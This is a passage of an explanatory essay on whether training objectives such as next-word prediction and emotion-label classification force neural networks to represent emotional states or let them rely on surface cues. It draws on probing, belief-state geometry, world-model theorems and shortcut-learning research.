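# Which training objectives require representing emotions rather than imitating their expression

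## What it means for a network to represent an emotion

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They now write condolence letters, sort customer complaints by mood and write dialogue for fictional characters, and related programs do similar work with faces and recorded speech. A program can do this work by copying the words and gestures that usually go with an emotion. It can also compute something that stands for the emotion itself and use that to predict what a person will say or do. Machine learning research can study which kinds of training push a program beyond copying, but the answer depends partly on what psychologists and philosophers mean by "emotion" and "representation".

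Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, describes a kitchen table set for two, as usual. One plate is untouched and the coffee is cold. Across from the woman's seat are a man's photograph and a small urn. The passage names no emotion, yet a human reader recognises grief at once. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, points out that a sentiment analyser working from lists of emotional words matches only "cold", which describes the coffee.

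If the doorbell rings next in the story, a system that has inferred grief can expect the widow to clear away the second plate before a neighbour sees it, or to ignore the bell, and to lay two places again tomorrow. The word-matching system has only the word "cold" to go on, so a continuation about the weather would fit just as well. If the urn and the photograph are replaced with a birthday cake and a phone with no messages, the word list returns the same result, because the plate is still untouched and the coffee still cold. But the woman is now probably hurt or cross with someone who is late, and she will act differently.

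Few modern systems are as crude as a word list, but a network trained on enough text could still learn that "urn" tends to appear near sad sentences, and produce a suitably sombre continuation without any information about the woman. That would be a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. This one would fail on a passage about a tea urn at a church fête. A good shortcut and an inference of grief might produce exactly the same text on Keeman's passage, so researchers have to change the conditions or look inside the network to tell them apart.

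### Networks, training and the tools for looking inside

The programs in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers. Text enters as lists of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and the last layer gives an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. For one word at one layer, they form a list, or vector, of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers in the models that Keeman studied.

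Training changes a network's adjustable values to minimise or maximise some quantity, the training objective. A language model usually minimises −log *p*, averaged over the text, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a *p* of 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no term for emotions, so information about an emotion improves the score only where it makes the next word easier to predict. An objective requires that information when a network cannot reach the best score on its data without it.

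Developers train models in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, which usually means learning to predict huge amounts of human-made data, and it produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower objective or dataset, and post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compare the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novel's author.

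Researchers often study a network's internal representations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. The common linear kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "grief" if the total passes a threshold. Probing doesn't change the network's activations. To see how changing them affects the network's behaviour, researchers use steering, in which they add or subtract a vector while the network runs.

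### State, expression, label and concept

A network might learn several things that people don't usually distinguish in everyday talk about emotions. An emotional state is the emotion a person or character has in a situation, whether or not it shows. Its expression is the words, tone, face or gestures that usually accompany it, and people can copy, hide or fake these. A label is the emotion word an observer attaches to someone. The concept of an emotion is general knowledge about that kind of emotion, such as that grief follows loss, returns on anniversaries, and can lead someone to set a place for the dead.

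A person's expression can differ from the emotion she feels. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who gets a poor exam result and treats it as evidence of personal failure, but smiles because a rival is present. She is sad, but people associate her expression with happiness, so an observer with only a photograph would probably label her happy. In the example, another student comes to believe that she is hiding sadness, feels concern and steps forward to comfort her. That student would presumably label her sad. The two observers can disagree about which emotion she feels even if they have the same concepts of happiness and sadness.

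Li and colleagues define the ways people manage emotional displays by comparing the felt emotion with the displayed one. In suppression, a person shows the emotion more weakly than they feel it, and in amplification, more strongly. In substitution, they show a different emotion, as the student does. In fabrication, they show an emotion when they feel neutral. A system that assumes the displayed emotion is the felt one will misjudge its intensity under suppression and amplification, and get the emotion itself wrong under substitution and fabrication.

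The probability that a happy person smiles, *p*(smile | happiness), is easily confused with the probability that a smiling person is happy, *p*(happiness | smile). In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference. They argue that it needs a link between expression and emotion that is reliable, specific to that emotion, general across people and settings, and valid as a measure of the state. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl on about 25% of the occasions when they are angry, and notes that they also scowl when they are not. Suppose, for illustration, that a man is angry 5% of the time, scowls at Barrett's estimated rate when angry, and scowls 5% of the rest of the time because he is concentrating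 or confused. Only about one in five of his scowls then comes from anger.

Labels vary with the observer too. Participants in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* judged photographs of actors differently when they also had the scenario the actor was portraying. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders, in Papua New Guinea, saw threat or aggression in the wide-eyed, gasping face that many psychologists treat as fear. A network trained on observers' labels therefore learns first to predict observers' judgments.

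Inside a network, representing an emotion concept can also differ from keeping track of a character's emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion vectors in Anthropic's model Claude, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one emotion concept. They report that these vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, but do not by themselves keep a lasting record of any one character's state. Representing the concept of an emotion does not imply feeling it, and whether any network feels anything is a separate question.

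### Three conditions for a representation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sets out looser and stricter senses in which researchers use the word "representation". In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter senses require the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use, or to actually affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues decline to rank these senses, since each suits some research. The strictest sense best fits the question of what training requires, because training corrects a network through its outputs, so an objective can only require information that the outputs depend on.

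On this stricter understanding, a network represents an emotion when researchers can read the emotion from a pattern in its activations, the reading holds across different cues, and changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour roughly as a change of emotion would change a person's.

Readability is the easiest to establish, but it shows little by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of methods for studying networks, points out that a probe can succeed by reading information left over from earlier processing that later parts of the network never use. The probe may also do part of the computation itself. *Probing Classifiers (2021)* quotes a warning that a complex probe can infer features the network does not use, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. But even a linear probe that reads sadness from "I was devastated by the loss" may be detecting either the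 sadness of the situation or just the word "devastated", and Keeman notes that accuracy on such sentences, however high, cannot show which.

Varying the cues deals with that last worry. A probe for grief should respond to a funeral urn, an unworn pair of baby shoes and a man still driving past the factory that closed, but not to a tea urn. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs (2024)* proposes a similar requirement for beliefs, called uniformity, and treats it as a matter of degree. That seems right for emotions too, because nobody can test every cue. Even a pattern that holds across all the cues in a study might represent something that often accompanies grief, such as death or bad news in general, or might have no effect on the network's behavior.

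Intervening on a pattern can show that it affects the network's behaviour without showing what it represents. For example, adding a vector that only makes "tears", "lonely" and "funeral" more likely would turn almost any text mournful. The vector would pass a careless steering test even if the network never produced that pattern when reading about the widow's table. To count as a representation of grief, a pattern must affect more than the number of sad words in the answer. Weakening it should also change what the network predicts the widow will do when the doorbell rings.

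A common further requirement is that a representation must be able to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* lists this as a criterion alongside information and use, while *Representation in large language models (2025)* argues that it is unnecessary. The latter also objects to tying representation to one particular task, as the philosopher Harding proposes, because the resulting claims are less general. The possibility of error is useful in practice even if it is not a criterion. If a network produces its happiness pattern for the smiling student and then wrongly predicts that she will celebrate, its representation of her state is mistaken, and the mistake explains the bad prediction. The loosest usage does not allow this explanation, because a correlation between an internal state and the world cannot be mistaken.

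### What there is to represent

Even if a pattern met all three conditions, it could still be unclear what the pattern captures, because there is no agreed account of what an emotion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear includes an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a focusing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these matter most and what holds them together.

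Basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential, treats a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, as evolved programs for dealing with recurrent problems such as escaping predators or losing a relative. Each program, once triggered, is supposed to produce its own coordinated changes in face, voice, body and action. If this is right, a network has a short list of categories to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find no convincing evidence for the distinctive bodily profiles, while defenders answer that people mask these profiles by regulating their emotions. Whatever its standing in biology, a short list is also of limited use for prediction, because a widow and a student with a poor exam result both count as sad but will behave very differently.

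Appraisal theories start from the person's evaluation of an event. The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that guilt arises when someone judges that an event matters to their goals, goes against them, involves a moral transgression and is their own fault. If the judgment about fault changes, so does the emotion. For example, if the widow comes to believe that a hospital error killed her husband, anger becomes likely, although the table looks the same. On this view, a network needs information about the event, what the person wants and believes, and what they can do. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of the theory to observers, who would first infer a person's appraisals and only then a category of emotion. A long-running objection is that the evidence, which comes largely from self-reports, shows what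 people believe makes an emotion appropriate rather than what causes it. This is a serious problem for a theory of human emotion, but it matters less for a network that learns from human writing, since the same beliefs shape how people write about each other.

Dimensional theories describe affect by valence, how pleasant it is, and arousal, how intense or activated it is. Calm and excitement are both pleasant, but calm is low in arousal and excitement is high. A network can represent these dimensions compactly, with two numbers, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models (2026)* treats them as a standard alternative to categories in the study of language models. But they leave out a good deal. Fear and anger have similar valence and arousal, since both are unpleasant and highly activated, yet a frightened person tends to move away from the source of the trouble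 and an angry person tends to move towards it. A network that represented only valence and arousal would need more information to predict which the person would do.

Constructionists treat valence and arousal as ingredients of emotion. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* describes the brain as making sense of sensations from the body and the surroundings by using learned emotion concepts, many of which come from a person's culture. In Barrett's version, fear is an unpleasant, highly aroused state that the person categorises as fear. What a network could learn about emotions would then depend heavily on whose writing it learned from. Barrett and colleagues give the example of *gigil*, the urge to squeeze something cute, for which English has no everyday word. Critics object that the theory confuses having an emotion with naming it, and that it seems to imply that infants and animals have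 no emotions.

The cross-cultural evidence is mixed. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little sign that people in a small-scale society in Tanzania read emotions in faces as a universal theory would predict. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which recorded reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan, found that facial movements largely shared their meaning across those cultures, with at least 21 distinct kinds of reported experience. But this finding is based on averages over many people, and individuals varied a great deal, so it is weaker evidence that one person's state can be read from their face.

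A network does not have to represent emotions the way people do. It will tend to represent whatever distinctions improve its score, which could be categories in one dataset and appraisals in another. Theories of emotion have more influence on what researchers find. A probe trained on six labels will sort every passage into one of those six, so it will label the widow's table as sadness whether the network has represented the loss of a husband or only that something unpleasant has happened. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses a finer measure, asking people and language models to rate 270 scenarios on 17 dimensions of appraisal. It examines the models' answers rather than their activations, so its results are evidence of how models rate emotions but do not test whether they meet the three conditions.

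## When good prediction depends on tracking a hidden emotion

A company wants to predict which customers will cancel their contracts after writing to its helpline. Half of these customers are angry and half are calm. Of the angry ones, 70% use the word "furious", and none of the calm ones do. Later, 80% of the angry customers and 10% of the calm ones cancel. A network could base its predictions on that word alone, or it could also use the rest of the message to work out who is angry. The second method predicts better here, and information theory provides a way to measure the difference.

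### The cost of relying on a cue

*Y* is the outcome (whether the customer cancels), *S* is the surface cue (whether "furious" appears) and *E* is the emotional state (angry or calm). We assume for now that a careful reader could always infer *E* from the wider context, for example because the angry customers mention that this is their third letter about the same fault. The network's loss on each customer is again −log *p*, but we now use base-2 logarithms to measure it in bits, so a *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit.

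A predictor gets the lowest average loss by giving the true probabilities in light of what it knows. The loss that remains is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of uncertainty, and *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) notes that entropy has this interpretation under log loss. The extra loss from using the cue and ignoring the emotion is therefore a difference between two entropies:

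*I*(*Y*; *E* | *S*) = *H*(*Y* | *S*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *E*)

*H*(*Y* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the outcome for a predictor that knows only the cue, and *H*(*Y* | *S*, *E*) is the uncertainty for one that also knows the emotion. Subtracting the second from the first gives the conditional mutual information, which is never negative and measures how much, on average, learning the emotion reduces uncertainty about the outcome for a predictor that already knows the cue.

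For 1,000 customers, the best forecasts look like this:

| Customers | Number | Number who cancel | Forecast from the word | Forecast from the word and the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, wrote "furious" | 350 | 280 | 80% | 80% |
| Angry, did not write it | 150 | 120 | 26% | 80% |
| Calm | 500 | 50 | 26% | 10% |

The word-based predictor cannot distinguish among the 650 customers who did not write "furious". Since 170 of them cancel, it gives each one a 26% chance of cancelling. Its average loss over all the customers is 0.792 bits, about 0.20 bits more than the 0.595 bits for the predictor that is also given who is angry. A predictor with no information would have an average loss of 0.993 bits, so the word provides about half of the improvement possible from knowing the emotion. Most of the extra loss comes from angry customers who did not write "furious". When one of them cancels,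 the loss is 1.93 bits for the word-based predictor and 0.32 bits for the other.

If every angry customer wrote "furious", relying on the word alone would add no loss, because the word would fully reveal the emotion. It would also add none if angry and calm customers cancelled at the same rate, because the emotion would not help predict cancellation. Otherwise, the extra loss depends on how often the word and the emotion fail to match in the data. If 95% of angry customers used the word instead of 70%, the extra loss would be only about 0.04 bits. When people in a dataset nearly always say what they feel, a network can therefore reduce its loss only slightly by learning anything beyond the words.

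A network needs to represent the emotion only where *I*(*Y*; *E* | *S*) is above zero, but a positive value does not prove that it must, because the value depends on which cues *S* includes. A network might also use exclamation marks, the number of earlier letters and the phrase "as I have already explained". Adding such cues to *S* can lower the value, which falls to zero if *S* includes the whole message, since a careful reader infers the anger from that same message. A positive value therefore shows that the cues in *S* are not enough on their own, but a longer list might be. If even a careful reader could only guess at the emotion, a network would gain less from inferring it than the formula suggests.

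### The differences that an ideal predictor must keep

A more general approach is to start from everything the predictor has seen and work out which differences matter for prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) do this in *Computational Mechanics* for any process that produces a sequence of symbols with statistics that do not change over time. They group two pasts together if and only if each possible future has the same probability after both. They call these groups causal states, though "causal" here means only that certain futures regularly follow certain pasts.

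They prove that knowing the current causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. They also prove that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, never combining pasts from different ones except in cases with zero probability. The proof rests on the fact that a mixture of different distributions is more uncertain than its parts are on average. In the helpline example, a single forecast of 26% for the 650 customers who did not write "furious" has an average log loss of 0.83 bits per customer, while separate forecasts for the angry and the calm ones average 0.53 bits.

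Causal states do not correspond one-to-one with emotions. If tired customers and sad customers behave identically from now on, they belong to the same causal state, and an ideal predictor does not need to distinguish them. Two customers may be equally angry but belong to different causal states because one's contract ends tomorrow and the other's has a year left. Prediction therefore requires information about an emotion only to the extent that the emotion affects what comes next in the data.

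How far ahead the predictor has to predict also matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor that only has to predict the next few symbols can merge two pasts that differ only in what follows those symbols, without predicting any worse. Suppose a grieving widow and a contented neighbour would both answer the door with "Good morning". A network that only had to predict the greeting could treat the two women alike, but one that had to predict the rest of the conversation would need to distinguish them.

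An ideal predictor must separate pasts that lead to different futures, but it can also keep apart pasts that lead to the same one. A table with a separate entry for every possible message would be an ideal predictor without connecting the customer who writes "furious" to the customer who coldly asks for the ombudsman's address. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the simplest ideal predictor makes these connections, but log loss does not reward simplicity. A network therefore needs a pattern that stands for anger across different cues only if it must also be compact or handle messages that were not in its training data.

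### Belief states in trained networks

A predictor usually can't be certain which hidden state a person is in, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities with each new observation. Together, the probabilities are called a belief state. The update multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation is in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a predictor might start with a probability of 0.5 that a customer is angry and 0.5 that the customer is calm. If a message without the word "furious" has a probability of 0.3 from an angry customer and 1 from a calm one, the products are 0.15 and 0.5, and the probability of anger falls to about 23% after such a message. If people's states can change between observations, the update also includes the probability of each change.

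Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained the transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The transformers received only the symbols. Because the researchers had chosen the processes, they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence, then check whether a linear map from the network's activations could recover those beliefs.

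One process had three hidden states and three symbols, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the ideal observer's possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used regression to fit a map from the network's 64-number activations to these belief states, and found a close copy of the fractal. It emerged gradually over training, which makes it unlikely to be a by-product of the architecture. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so regression would not have produced the fractal from just any large set of numbers.

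Another process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. The ideal observer has 36 belief states, many of which give identical probabilities for the next symbol. The network largely kept these states separate, even though it could have merged them without losing anything it needed to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs well (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (0.31). Shai and colleagues explain that a difference with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, in which case a predictor that has discarded it will do worse. By the same reasoning, representing the widow's grief while she is still saying "Good morning" could help a network trained on whole stories predict what comes later.

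This argument is stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network keeps only a running summary of what it has read, so the summary must contain anything it will need later. A transformer can look back at the earlier text at every step, so it could in principle wait to infer the widow's grief until it becomes relevant. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory implies much less for transformers, and treat their results as evidence that transformers keep the information anyway.

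The processes in these experiments had between three and five hidden states and at most three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) came closer to realistic conditions by putting data from hidden Markov models into the prompts of openly available language models. The belief states were linearly readable from the activations, and changing them changed the models' predictions. However, next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the changes may have worked only through the part of the belief state that determines those probabilities.

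*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking text. The network trained on this text tracked a noisier version of the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the variable. A control network trained without the planted variable did not reproduce those beliefs, but a linear map from its activations could still predict the current value better than chance, because the features used to plant the variable occur naturally in language. Emotions are also common in ordinary text, so a probe for anger could beat chance even on a network that doesn't track anger as a hidden variable.

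### When the conditions change

So far the customers have behaved the same way in training and in use. If the company now installs a filter that deletes "furious" from every message, the word-based predictor gives everyone a 26% chance of cancelling, but 45% still cancel. Its loss rises to 1.11 bits, compared with 0.99 bits if it ignored the messages and gave everyone a 45% chance. A predictor that infers anger from the rest of the message still has a loss of only about 0.60 bits.

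Richens and Everitt (2024) generalize this kind of example in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and measure its regret, which is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem covers hidden variables as well as visible ones, and when regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it.

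The proof relies on the point at which an agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a customer will cancel without seeing any messages, and an experimenter makes a known share of customers angry and the rest calm. With the rates above, the chance of cancelling passes 50% when about 57% of customers are angry, so a good agent switches its bet there. An agent whose behaviour reflected other rates would generally switch at a different share. By trying many such mixtures, the experimenter can work out the probabilities and the causal links between the variables from the agent's choices alone.

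Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the usual links between symptoms and illness no longer hold, and the doctor cannot experiment on patients to learn the new ones. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A counsellor whose clients take medication that flattens their expressions would need similar knowledge.

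The theorem applies only to an agent that does well under changes to every relevant variable, including the hidden ones, and that is told which change has occurred. Such an agent needs to learn only about variables that influence its goal, and the result fails in a few finely balanced environments. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. That is reasonable for forecasting cancellations, but not for talking to an angry customer, whose anger will depend on the reply. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

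Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at agents that pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. They set the agent either-or goals. For instance, it might have to commit in advance either to at most six of its next ten apologies calming a customer, or to more than six. Its choices as the threshold varies reveal how likely an apology is to work. If *P* is the true probability that an action has some result, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals and *δ* is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then the estimate of *P* is wrong by at most

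√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For a *P* of 0.5 and a *δ* of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 when *n* is 10 and about 0.07 when *n* is 100. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about what its actions do. But if all of an agent's goals concern the next step, we can't infer anything about these probabilities from its choices, even if it is optimal. This exception doesn't apply to next-word prediction, because a language model has to give probabilities and log loss penalises wrong ones.

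Richens and colleagues also show that pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent that always works with the same customers and sees their messages unfiltered can rely on the correlation between anger and the word "furious" without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction once someone can delete the word from the messages.

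The biggest gap in the 2025 theorem for emotions is its assumption that the agent can fully observe the environment, because an emotional state isn't fully visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, but only if the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying state. For example, an agent whose goal is for the customer to be calm would need information about anger that an agent whose goal is a polite reply might never need. Training on the first goal is difficult because someone has to find out whether the customer really is calm.

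In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies what an agent must remember to predict well. Suppose two customers' latest messages are identical, but one customer is angry and has an 80% chance of cancelling, while the other is calm and has a 10% chance. An agent whose memory treats them as the same has to bet the same way on both, and its best option is to bet that both will stay. It will then be right about the angry customer 20% of the time instead of a possible 80%, a relative loss of 75%. It loses nothing on the calm customer, so its average loss is 37.5%, exactly the minimum that Nayebi's theorem gives for these numbers. An agent with a lower average loss on such pairs must be remembering something that separates them.

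Nayebi's result needs only good average performance, which makes it easier to apply to real systems than the theorems about worst cases. It also has a clear limit, which is that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. (The paper also argues that agents facing shifting conditions need lasting internal variables that resemble emotions, but these would concern the agent's own situation rather than anyone else's feelings.)

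### One model or many local rules

The theorems apply to agents that perform well across the full range of tests. Real networks learn from finite data, have a limited number of parameters, and are often good at some tasks and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent at only some of the goals it could face, its behaviour may fit several models of the environment, including wrong ones.

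A difference of 0.20 bits can also be too small to matter. If cancellations make up one in a thousand of a network's training predictions, tracking anger improves its average score by only 0.0002 bits, and it may gain more by using its capacity for something else. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a transformer's activations can hold, so a network would have to compress it, and nobody yet knows what it would keep. Limited capacity could lead a network to drop rare emotions, but it could also lead the network to use one pattern for all the signs of anger instead of storing each sign separately.

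Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence I have seen that excellent prediction doesn't require a unified model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The transformer's answers gave a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five laws left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law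 every time.

I think part of this failure fits the condition for customers. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path when its sun is much heavier, so tracking it hardly helps a network predict paths. This can't explain why distance is missing, since the network receives the positions directly. The network seems to have learned many rules that each work for certain orbits, rather than a single law.

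Vafa and colleagues ran related tests with the board game Othello. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board position, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer to different move sequences that led to the same position. The networks often didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still had the correct set of legal next moves, which was enough for the network's original task. A network trained on dialogue might similarly fail to distinguish a grieving person from an embarrassed one because both tend to say "I'm fine".

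These tests measure how easily a network learns a new task, which is not quite the same as measuring what it uses in its original one. A network could track the board while choosing moves but not use that information when learning something new. Still, a network with one general representation of the board would presumably have learned these tasks more easily. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also cites work from 2024 in which networks passed standard tests for having a model of the world while their internal states contradicted each other. For emotions, the risk is that a network handles grief well in stories about funerals and anger well in complaints, but does so with unrelated rules that fail in a setting that mixes the two.

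### Having the information without a single vector

A network that needs information about an emotion doesn't have to store it as one vector. In the process with the two random bits, Shai and colleagues could read the belief states from the combined activations of all the layers, but not from any single layer. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solved the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So training tends to produce the linear patterns they found, but prediction does not strictly require them.

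Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and store only what the tests require, their memories must contain the same information, though one may be a reversible recoding of the other. For example, one network might store whether a customer is angry and whether the customer is polite. Another might store whether the customer is angry, plus a value that is 1 for "angry and polite" or "calm and rude" and 0 otherwise. Each pair can be computed from the other, but a linear probe for politeness would succeed on the first network and fail on the second.

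A failed search for an emotion vector is weak evidence that a network lacks information about the emotion. The network could separately track what a widow has lost, whom she blames and what she is likely to do next, and combine these only when a prediction requires it, roughly in line with appraisal theories. Training sometimes produces a much simpler representation, such as a single unit that tracks sentiment in a network trained to predict product reviews, but researchers have to check for this in each network.

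### Would perfect imitation need the emotion anyway?

One might object that the contrast between imitating an expression and representing an emotion is confused. To imitate the widow perfectly in every possible scene, a network would have to predict that she lays two places at the table, hides the second plate from the neighbour and breaks down when she finds a coat she had forgotten about. A network that predicted all of this would already have everything that tracking her grief could add. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point more generally in a 2023 interview that Shai and colleagues quote, saying that good next-token prediction "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token.

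I think the objection is correct about the information an imitator needs. If her grief affects what she does in any of the scenes, a perfect imitator must distinguish scenes in which she is grieving from otherwise similar ones in which she isn't, for the reason Shalizi and Crutchfield give. An imitator that doesn't represent the emotion will therefore imitate her imperfectly in at least one scene.

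Still, training a network to imitate people won't necessarily make it represent their emotions. The enormous table would also imitate the widow perfectly, but it has no pattern that stands for grief across scenes, so changing one entry would affect only one scene. No real network could store such a table, but a network with many local rules is a partial version of it. Training also covers only some scenes, and a network can do very well on those by using cues that would fail elsewhere.

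The objection also depends on the emotion making a difference somewhere in the data. Take the student who smiles after a bad exam result because a rival is watching. If the training data consist of photographs of students, and the task is to predict the next photograph taken in the same room, her sadness may never affect the right answer. A network could then predict perfectly without representing it. If the data also include what she writes to a friend that evening, the smile alone is no longer enough to predict what comes next, and inferring how she felt could improve the network's predictions.

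## Training on emotion labels and the shortcuts it allows

A typical training example for emotion recognition pairs a person's photograph, recording or sentence with an emotion word that someone else chose, and the network learns to predict that word. Most datasets contain nothing like the student's message to her friend, and training would probably count "sad" as a mistake for the photograph of her smiling.

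### From a recording to a loss

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, trained a typical system on IEMOCAP, a dataset of about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between actors. Annotators chose one or more emotions for each line from a list. The researchers kept the happy, sad, angry and neutral lines and dropped any the annotators did not agree on. Their audio network received measurements of pitch, loudness and voice quality for overlapping 32-millisecond slices. It combined neighbouring slices, averaged the results over the line, and output a probability for each of the four emotions.

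The loss on each line is again −log *p*, but *p* is now the probability that the network gave to the annotators' label. Suppose a woman says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and three of five annotators choose "neutral" while two choose "sad". *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) uses MELD, a collection of television dialogue in which such cases are decided by majority vote. Under that rule, the label is "neutral". Even if the woman is close to tears, a network that puts nearly all its probability on "sad" and only 0.05 on "neutral" has a loss of 3.0 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a network that gives "neutral" a probability of 0.5.

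If *X* is the clip, *L* the label and *E* the woman's emotional state, then *I*(*L*; *E* | *X*) is the extra loss from ignoring her state. It is zero whenever the annotators had only the clip, because her state can affect their labels only through what they saw and heard. The target of ordinary emotion recognition is therefore perceived expression, and a network can reach the lowest possible loss by predicting what annotators will perceive. On the helpline, by contrast, anger made customers cancel whether or not it showed in their messages.

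Annotators sometimes infer a person's state from context, and a network then has to match their inference. An annotator who knows that a woman has just come from a funeral may label her flat "I'm fine" as sad. But MELD's clips last 3.6 seconds on average, so a network that receives them one at a time has little context to use. In many other speech datasets, the label records which emotion the actor was told to perform, whether or not the actor felt it.

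Dropping the lines on which annotators disagree makes the problem worse. Pepino and colleagues describe this practice as standard but not ideal. It probably removes many of the lines in which the expression is a poor guide to the emotional state, and training on those lines would push a network to use more than the expression.

### Why training favours easy cues

Although a network could still learn more about emotions than its labels require, research on shortcuts suggests that it often learns less. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from computer vision, language processing and other fields. In one well-known case, networks trained on photographs classify objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkly.

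This preference would be reasonable if texture were the better predictor. To test whether ease of extraction also matters, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a dataset in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label and how easy it was to extract. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string carried an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining several digits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

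When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. A forecaster with only the 80% feature loses about 0.25 bits more per new example than one with only the 90% feature. That difference is larger than the word-based predictor's loss on the helpline. The hard feature also largely disappeared from the network's activations, and decoders could recover it reliably only in networks that used it.

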